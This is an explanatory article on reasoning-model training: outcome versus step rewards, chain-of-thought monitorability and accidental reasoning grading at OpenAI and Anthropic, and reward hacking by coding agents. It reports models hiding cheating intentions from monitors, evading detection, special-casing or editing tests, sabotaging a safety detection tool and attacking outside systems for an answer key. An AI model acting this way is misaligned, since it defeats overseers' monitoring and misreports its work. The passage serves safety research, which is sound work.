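For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. A trace with 900 such words out of 1,000 gets 0.9 added to the rest of its reward. This is a soft constraint on the trace, because switching languages can still give the model a higher expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer enough.

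To test how the reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language mixing grew steadily worse without the reward, while with it the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable traces. It did not report the same experiment on the full-sized model, where the effect could be different.

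R1 also differed from R1-Zero in other ways. Before reinforcement learning, it imitated thousands of traces that annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational style. Later stages added about 800,000 further examples and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores at four points were:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after imitating readable traces | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
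|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The final R1 follows instructions far better, but R1-Zero still scores higher on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. DeepSeek attributes the drop in the second column to the small number of readable traces. Too much changed between the two models to say how much of the remaining gap, if any, comes from the language reward. Because of the rewriting, R1's chatty, first-person style comes from DeepSeek's examples, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what a model develops on its own.

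### Right answers without sound reasoning

All the mathematics scores above count only correct final answers. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people also checked the reasoning of models trained with outcome rewards. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly, but their reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those 117. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 correct answers and no sound solutions.

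Here, unlike in grade-school problems, "unsound" reasoning includes incomplete arguments as well as false ones. If a problem asks for the largest number with some property, a model can try small cases, find a pattern and give the right number without showing that the pattern continues. That earns the accuracy reward, but an olympiad judge would give it few marks. Because DeepSeek had left proofs out of its training data, training did little to teach its models the difference.

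*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) made a similar comparison on problems shortlisted for the Olympiad and concluded that evaluating mathematical reasoning by final answers alone is "fundamentally flawed". On problems with no explicit final answer, the models more often invented facts or proposed a solution without verifying it.

An answer check can catch more faulty reasoning if the problems are ones where unjustified guesses tend to fail. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025), whose problems were selected this way, describes a model that assumed without justification that the best solution to an optimisation problem was symmetric. Its answer was 3081, while the correct one was 2625. On other problems the same shortcut can produce the right answer, and then only a check of the reasoning will reveal the mistake.

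These studies did not train matching models with and without step grades, so they cannot establish that outcome rewards cause unsound reasoning. The best evidence for that is a 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which adding checks on individual claims made the reasoning much more accurate but left the answers about as good as before.

### What outcomes can teach in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not need far more data than learning from steps, even though each run gets only one grade.

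In their setting, each of the T steps in a run has a hidden reward, and the learner sees only the total. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals, then uses those estimates as if somebody had labelled every step. Suppose there are n independent recorded runs, all from one policy (a rule for choosing steps), and the true step rewards are among N candidates. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every policy π:

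error in the estimated value of π ≤ constant × T^(3/2) × √(C × ln(N/δ) / n)

A policy's value is the average total reward it earns. For a given accuracy, the number of runs the bound requires grows with T³, where T is the number of steps, so doubling T multiplies the number of runs by eight. This polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth, in which each extra step would multiply the number of runs.

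C measures coverage, or how well the recorded runs represent what π would do. Each possible step in each situation has a ratio, which is how often π gets there and takes that step divided by how often the recorded policy did. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the recorded runs chose at random, and π always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is 2, because the recorded runs took the first option half the time. Only one recorded run in 1,024 would match π from beginning to end, so the ratio for whole runs is 1,024. Researchers had generally assumed that learning from outcomes depends on the whole-run ratio, but Jia and colleagues showed that C is enough.

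Errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel within a run. To address this problem, the proof relies on situations that many runs share. Suppose beginnings A and B lead to the same situation, and ending C can follow either. If the errors cancel in both runs, A–C and B–C, the estimates for A and B must be wrong by the same amount, so they still rank the two beginnings correctly.

For language models, however, the situation is normally all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. In the ten-step example, C rises from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage become essentially the same when each token counts as a step. The theorem still holds, but its requirement of adequate coverage becomes very hard to meet for long texts.

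The theorem also doesn't guarantee sound steps. It is about the total reward, so credit can move from one step to another in the estimates as long as the totals are right. It also defines the outcome as the sum of the step rewards. If every true line earned a point, Mara's solution would get zero, whereas DeepSeek's answer check would give it full marks. The theorem can cover an answer check too, by giving the whole reward to the last step, but the learner then learns to get right answers, whether or not the steps are sound.

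Jia and colleagues also studied a common method of grading steps from outcomes, which completes a partial solution many times and counts the successes. They proved that the change in the chance of success is a valid step reward. If a line raises the chance from 40% to 70%, its reward is 0.3. Using the new chance itself, 0.7, as the reward can lead to a worse policy. Either way, a false line can get a good grade if it helps to reach the answer.

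### How information about early steps fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final results it takes to find out whether a particular early step was good. Final results are imperfect evidence because later steps can ruin a good start or correct a bad one.

Emadi measures the blurring with a number η between 0 and 1, the largest share of the difference between a good and a bad step that can survive each later step. In a simple case with two possible states, "on track" and "off track", and a 5% chance of switching at each step, η is 0.81. If Δ² is the size of the difference right after step t, the number of outcomes needed is at least about

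1 / (η^(T−t) × Δ²)

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, judging a step 20 steps from the end takes at least about 80 outcomes, and judging one 100 steps from the end takes at least about 380,000. Solving the formula for distance gives the critical horizon, the furthest step from the end that a given number of outcomes can judge. A million outcomes cover about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. At η = 0.9, doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps.

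GRPO samples many solutions to the same problem, but this helps less than it seems to, because solutions from the same starting point tend to share errors. If the correlation between their results is 0.2, 16 samples are equivalent to only 4 independent ones, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than 5.

Emadi's result does not contradict Jia and colleagues' earlier theorem, which requires good coverage, because the coverage ratio in Emadi's setting grows exponentially with the number of steps. Emadi also counts a run as successful only if every step is valid, which suits proofs better than adding up points for each valid step. Under a sum, a hundred-step proof with one false step would be invalid but still earn 99 points out of 100.

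R1-Zero learned to write very long traces from outcomes alone despite these limits. This may be partly because an outcome carries the least information about errors that the model later corrects, and those errors do little harm to the final answer. They matter more to someone who wants every step to be sound. Emadi's steps are also units of reasoning that can each take many tokens. Emadi tested the predictions on artificial chains and on GSM8K, whose solutions are short, so the value of η for traces like R1-Zero's is still unknown.

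The results also suggest a compromise between grading only the answer and grading every step. With a check partway through, information about an early step only has to last until that check. If every step degrades this information equally, evenly spaced checks are best. For a 300-step solution and a horizon of 110 steps, two checks, at steps 100 and 200, would be enough, since no step would be more than 100 steps from the next check or the final answer.

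### When outcome training improves step checking

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* also explains when a reward for judging whether a solution's answer is right will teach a model to check the steps. The researchers derived a lower bound on how much information about the correctness of the steps the model's written reasoning must contain:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty − outcome error − leftover uncertainty

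All the terms are in bits. The initial uncertainty is how unsure the model is about the answer before it writes anything. The outcome error term depends on how often the model's verdict is wrong. The leftover uncertainty is how unsure someone would still be about the answer after learning which steps are correct. If the model starts with even odds (1 bit), is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the leftover is 0.1 bits, its reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If the leftover is 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

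The gap between judging the answer and judging the steps is small in school mathematics, because a false line usually makes the answer wrong. It should be larger for the olympiad problems above, where half of the right answers came with unsound reasoning. It also appears to be larger for agents, which can fail by leaving something out even when each recorded step is reasonable. Consistent with this, training improved two 4-billion-parameter models' scores for finding the first wrong line in mathematics by 14 and 25 points, but their scores for finding the first wrong step in agents' traces by only 2.5 and 5.4 points.

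The gain depended on the written reasoning. When the researchers had the first of these models give its verdicts without any, its mathematics score rose by 0.7 points instead of 14.

The effect can also reverse during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging answers, but its ability to find wrong lines peaked early and then declined. The researchers suspect that it found a shortcut for recognising wrong answers without checking each line. A version first trained on R1's traces improved at both tasks. For models at risk, they suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the written reasoning starts to get shorter. This method requires no step labels.

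## Frontier reasoning models: leaving the written reasoning ungraded

DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning ungraded because it had no reliable way to grade it. But OpenAI leaves the reasoning of its most capable models ungraded because it wants to read that reasoning for signs of mistakes or misbehaviour. How well this works depends on the model's monitorability, or how reliably an observer can tell what the model is doing from its chain of thought and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing down its intention.

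OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* restates the company's commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models. This is meant to keep the models' reasoning honest by leaving it unconstrained.

### Why a grade would spoil the evidence

Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 points on average and a cheating attempt earns 1. A developer adds a grader that reads the reasoning and takes off 0.5 whenever the model writes that it is going to cheat. Cheating openly now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, so training discourages it. But cheating without mentioning it still earns 1, so training may only teach the model to stop writing about cheating. Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is then weak evidence of honest work, because dishonest runs don't mention it either.

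OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for bad intentions in its reasoning learned to hide them and kept misbehaving, as The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports.

Google has since measured the effect in a small training run that did not contribute to any of its products. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The share of reward hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant. The grader's access to the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, but one small run is not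 enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

Concern about this extends beyond OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several competing AI companies, warns that monitorability may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies develop and publish standard tests of monitorability.

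### Scoring monitorability

OpenAI's own test uses a second language model as the monitor. The monitor reads what the first model wrote and did, and judges whether a particular property is present, such as cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a run that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears a run that doesn't. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and deciding by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

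OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. But reading more of the reasoning does not always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have led the monitor to overlook violations, or two models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison included, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

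Ungraded reasoning can also be incomplete. According to Exame, in 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A hint can influence the written steps without being named in them, so some of the traces that didn't mention the hint may have been more faithful than these figures suggest.

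### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own policy. It had built software to detect grading of the chain of thought, run it on earlier training, and found that graders had access to the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores contributed to the reward.

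OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, which published its assessment in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the training runs, or trajectories, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and when OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, its score was unaffected. OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

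Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. Its main objection is that the comparison is imprecise. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If slightly different instructions change 3% of verdicts, the comparison cannot rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

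A 1% effect could matter because frontier training runs are so large. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those were in affected trajectories and the reasoning influenced 1% of the grades, that leaves

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000 tokens

That could still be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI had run its own experiments, all but one with more affected samples than any released model, and found no substantial changes. Redwood Research considered this good evidence about the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rarer property might respond differently.

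Redwood gives the example of a model that mentions a harmful long-term goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 in every million trajectories overall. If the grader lowered the reward each time, the model could learn to leave such goals out. Its monitorability score might not change, because the rest of its reasoning would be the same. A monitor would probably still catch the model taking a damaging action, since the reasoning about that action would remain. But OpenAI would have lost an early warning about what the model was inclined to do. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that something like this had happened.

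### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that gave the reward function access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because its staff were unclear about whether they meant to avoid this.

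Redwood Research argued that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one such input is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%. A better test for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in a finished run and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

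Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case for these models, so the practical harm was probably limited. The incidents matter more as evidence that a company may not know whether it has followed this policy until it checks, and that outsiders depend on what the company tells them. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own chains of thought out of training, before OpenAI made its disclosure.

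### How grades on outputs reach the reasoning

Training changes the written reasoning even if no grader sees it. With GRPO, for example, a good grade for the output also reinforces the reasoning before it, whether or not that reasoning was candid.

The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so habits can carry over from one to the other. If a grader rewards answers that sound confident and never mention shortcuts, the network may stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning too. Redwood Research calls this spillover and thinks it could plausibly have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading of their reasoning did. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on any habit of leaving things out.

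Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, suspects that spillover is the main reason Anthropic's models seem to write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Greenblatt's explanation, offered as a guess, is that Claude models do not distinguish sharply between the space for thinking and the space for the answer, and sometimes think in the answer, where graders can see it. Even if this is right, a model that omits reasoning it could do without has not necessarily become better at solving hard problems silently.

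Outcome training does not always make reasoning less informative. Earlier researchers had reported that monitorability sometimes improves, as a "free gift", early in reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this across several model families and found that the improvement depended strongly on the training data, including its diversity. So a developer who grades only outputs cannot assume that the reasoning will stay as it was, and has to measure monitorability to know whether it has risen or fallen.

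### From 1.7% to 60.9%

Controllability measures whether a model could shape its reasoning if it had a motive to. It is the share of cases in which the model follows an instruction about its own chain of thought. OpenAI's test set has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as "use only lowercase letters" or "avoid this word". A high score is worrying because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also do so without being asked.

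In March 2026, OpenAI's tests of how well 13 models could control their own reasoning gave reassuring results. No current frontier model scored above 15.4%, while scores for controlling final answers were much higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%. The models often noticed that they were failing but continued to fail. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of GPT-5.2, which had to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used it, and then used it four more times.

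The reassurance did not last long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports the scores of three successive OpenAI models on reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The length range matters because models follow an instruction less reliably the longer they reason. OpenAI had earlier reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but at 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens), so that figure does not belong in the same series.

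OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released Astra in September, states that monitorability has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

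Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and obeying such an instruction is different from choosing to hide something. Astra also did well on other safety measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors that raise these flags rely partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating reasoning will get fewer flags even if its behaviour is no better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes in a later note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring.

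Researchers can also raise controllability deliberately. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, trained models to follow one set of instructions about their reasoning and then tested them on OpenAI's set. Controllability on OpenAI's set rose by 5.9% on average. The two sets are similar, and METR did not establish what happens when models work as agents. Still, the result suggests that some of the models' earlier difficulty came from a lack of practice.

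### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, a design change that seemed to explain the decline. Kahn also reported that safety experts feared this design would make reasoning harder to monitor.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the previous layer's results, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can follow one another before the network produces its next token. A written chain of thought gets around this limit because the network can write down an intermediate result, read it back as input, and run it through the whole stack again. If a problem needs more consecutive calculations than the stack allows, some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text,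 where a monitor can read them.

Recurrent depth passes the internal numbers through some of the layers several times before the network writes anything. Take an imaginary network with 60 layers. If the middle 20 run four times, each token goes through

20 + (4 × 20) + 20 = 120 layers of calculation

although the network still stores only 60 layers of weights. It can do twice as much consecutive work between one written token and the next. This is a step towards latent reasoning, although Astra still writes a chain of thought.

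Monitorability depends only partly on how much a model calculates silently. A looped network may still write out its reasoning in full, and an ordinary network can gain the same depth from extra layers, though this means storing more weights. Sify reports that the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka considers the link between looping and Astra's hidden reasoning much weaker than some headlines suggested. Looping is years old, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it caused the decline.

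### Architecture or general capability

The reports about recurrent depth led to a public argument. Greenblatt wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra used the technique. OpenAI says monitorability fell mostly because the model became more capable in general.

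The controllability scores favour OpenAI on one point, because controllability rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, before Astra, the model that the reports of recurrent depth are about. Other companies' models also show high controllability. Cheng notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning better than earlier models and that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

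OpenAI published a study of the causes in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured controllability and "no-CoT capability", which is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and compared both with the base model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

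Models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also increased this ability. Controllability, by contrast, rose because of reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text. Pachocki and colleagues concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict OpenAI's own result from March, in which a small open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during such training. The difference may be because that model was trained only on mathematics, while frontier models are trained on a much wider mix of tasks, many of which reward following instructions closely.

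Each side is therefore partly right. If the November study is correct, recurrent depth probably did little to raise Astra's controllability to 60.9%, but it may well have helped the model solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a better architecture can both add depth and lower perplexity. OpenAI counts lower perplexity as greater capability, but some of that capability may come from the disputed design.

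draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, agrees that better prediction reliably leads to more silent reasoning, and argues that architecture can increase it further. One question is whether Astra follows the trend that earlier models set. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Astra looks on trend in OpenAI's analysis because OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the line. Without Astra, the model lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. If that figure holds up, it is the best evidence for the critics so far. It is second-hand, though, and one unusual model cannot show which of its many differences made it unusual.

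Both proxies have limits as well. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors. It also describes a way to preserve monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons at length, which can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, and competition makes that extra computation harder to accept. The Stack reports that Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, called for developers to agree on shared limits for monitorability to avoid a "race to the bottom".

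### Training for informative reasoning

If leaving the reasoning ungraded does not keep it informative, developers could try to train for informativeness. It is difficult to do this without also training the model to write what a particular reader favors. One of the three methods in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses rewards based on a monitor, and measured monitorability generally improved. But these rewards train the model to satisfy the monitor, which is what leaving the reasoning ungraded was meant to avoid.

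Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a method that needs no monitor. The model writes n chains of thought z_1, …, z_n for the same prompt x, each followed by an output o_i. The reward measures how much better an output's own reasoning predicts it than the whole group of chains does on average:

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

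Here |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens, and P is the probability the model itself assigns to the output. Suppose the model writes four chains and the first leads to a one-token answer. That answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be log(1) = 0, because the reasoning would add no information about the answer beyond the prompt. The average reward over many runs estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output.

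A model could exploit the information reward by learning a private code in which an innocuous phrase stands for a particular output. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in what the model outputs after a given chain of thought. They apply the information reward only to the reasoning tokens and the penalty only to the output tokens. They also cap the reward for the most informative chains in each group, so that training concentrates on the rest.

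The researchers first tested the new training on a model they had already trained to reason more briefly, as developers do to save money. A language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On hard science questions, shortening lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

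A harder test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor:

| Model | Cheating solutions | Correct solutions | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

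By OpenAI's formula, monitorability rises from about 0.01 to 0.44 with the information reward alone, and to 0.36 with the penalty added. Yet the higher-scoring version solved fewer than half as many problems as the other and caused five times as many false alarms. Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. Much of the benefit came from the model cheating far less often.

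In their summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) also report gains for models whose reasoning nobody had damaged first. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning had more influence on the final answer. The results are small-scale by frontier standards, and the method cannot guarantee that a model won't learn to manage its reasoning selectively.

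The reward is a soft constraint on the trace as a whole, like DeepSeek's language-consistency reward. It is not a step constraint, because it compares the whole chain of thought with the output that follows and does not require any line to be true. If Mara's solution ends with "34 − 6 = 30", a reader can still predict the answer 30 from two false sums. The reward is not an endpoint constraint either, because two runs with the same prompt and output can earn different rewards. It also depends on the other chains in the group, so nobody could compute it from a single run.

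The method also puts direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has committed to avoiding. A developer who adopted the method would have to replace that commitment with a narrower commitment not to reward reasoning based on a grader's assessment of it.

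## Coding agents: rewarding passed tests or approving each action

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It is an endpoint constraint, because a program passes or fails regardless of how it was written. Passing tests is a convenient reward for training coding agents, which write and edit software through tools such as a file editor and a command line. But a test covers only the inputs its writer chose, and an agent often works in the same folders as the tests, so it can read them and sometimes change them.

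Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, meaning the middle value once the numbers are in order. Three tests check the function. The agent submits one that simply returns the last number in the list:

| List | Median | Function returns | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 9, 1, 4 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 1, 2, 9 | 2 | 9 | no |

The function passes every test but doesn't compute medians. A few more tests would expose it, but an agent that can read the tests can pass any number of them by writing a function that recognises each tested list and returns a stored answer. An agent that can edit the tests can change the expected answers to match what its function returns. A mathematical proof could cover every possible list, but most software comes only with tests.

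### Tests that no honest program can pass

A passed test doesn't normally reveal whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests so that an agent can pass them only by cheating. Its programming tasks come from LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs to fix in projects with many files. In the "one-off" version of a task, a language model changed one expected value, as if a test required the median of 3, 1, 2 to be 3. In the "conflicting" version, the model added a test that contradicted an existing one.

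The agents had instructions to follow the written description, to stop and point out any faulty tests, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5, the best-performing model in the study, cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench.

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also used methods that didn't break the ban on editing. Some detected the test and treated it as a special case. Some returned an object that compares as equal to anything. Others had the function count how often it had run and change its answer accordingly, so that it could pass two contradictory tests in turn.

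Small changes to the set-up had large effects on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

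The instructions mattered less on SWE-bench, where looser wording raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%. The option to ask for a person reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all successful cheating but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them preserved performance and blocked the Claude models' most common way of cheating, but not the subtler ones.

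Detecting cheats afterwards was harder in large projects. Language models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a similar benchmark, found that a language model was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and that running extra tests the agent had never seen added very little. The cheats that remain a problem are probably those where readers could disagree about whether the code is a cheat.

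### What cheating in training does to other behaviour

Learning to cheat on programming tasks can lead a model to do more than write bad code, according to evidence Anthropic published in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Without being trained to, it also began to consider harmful goals and feign compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

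Strict warnings against cheating during training unexpectedly made the wider misbehaviour worse, while instructions that permitted cheating greatly reduced it. Strict instructions worked well in ImpossibleBench, but there Zhong and colleagues were instructing models that had already been trained. In Anthropic's experiment, training still rewarded solutions that cheated, so under a strict warning it reinforced disobedience as well as cheating. Anthropic theorises that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. It uses the technique of permitting cheating as a backstop in its real training.

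A backstop is needed because faulty checks are common even at a leading company. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April 2026 to review them. More than 10% of those in use had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that they knew to be vulnerable. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems without authorisation to get an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. When no grader was in view and misbehaviour could not earn a reward, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged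 research or tried to preserve itself. The 2025 model, by contrast, did sabotage research. Both studies suggest that the damage is hard to detect in ordinary conversation.

Cheating learned on low-stakes tasks can also spread to high-stakes ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training GPT-4.1 to cheat on low-harm tasks raised its rate of successful cheating on high-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so cheating would spread between them more easily than it would in real work.

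### Cheating rates in late 2026

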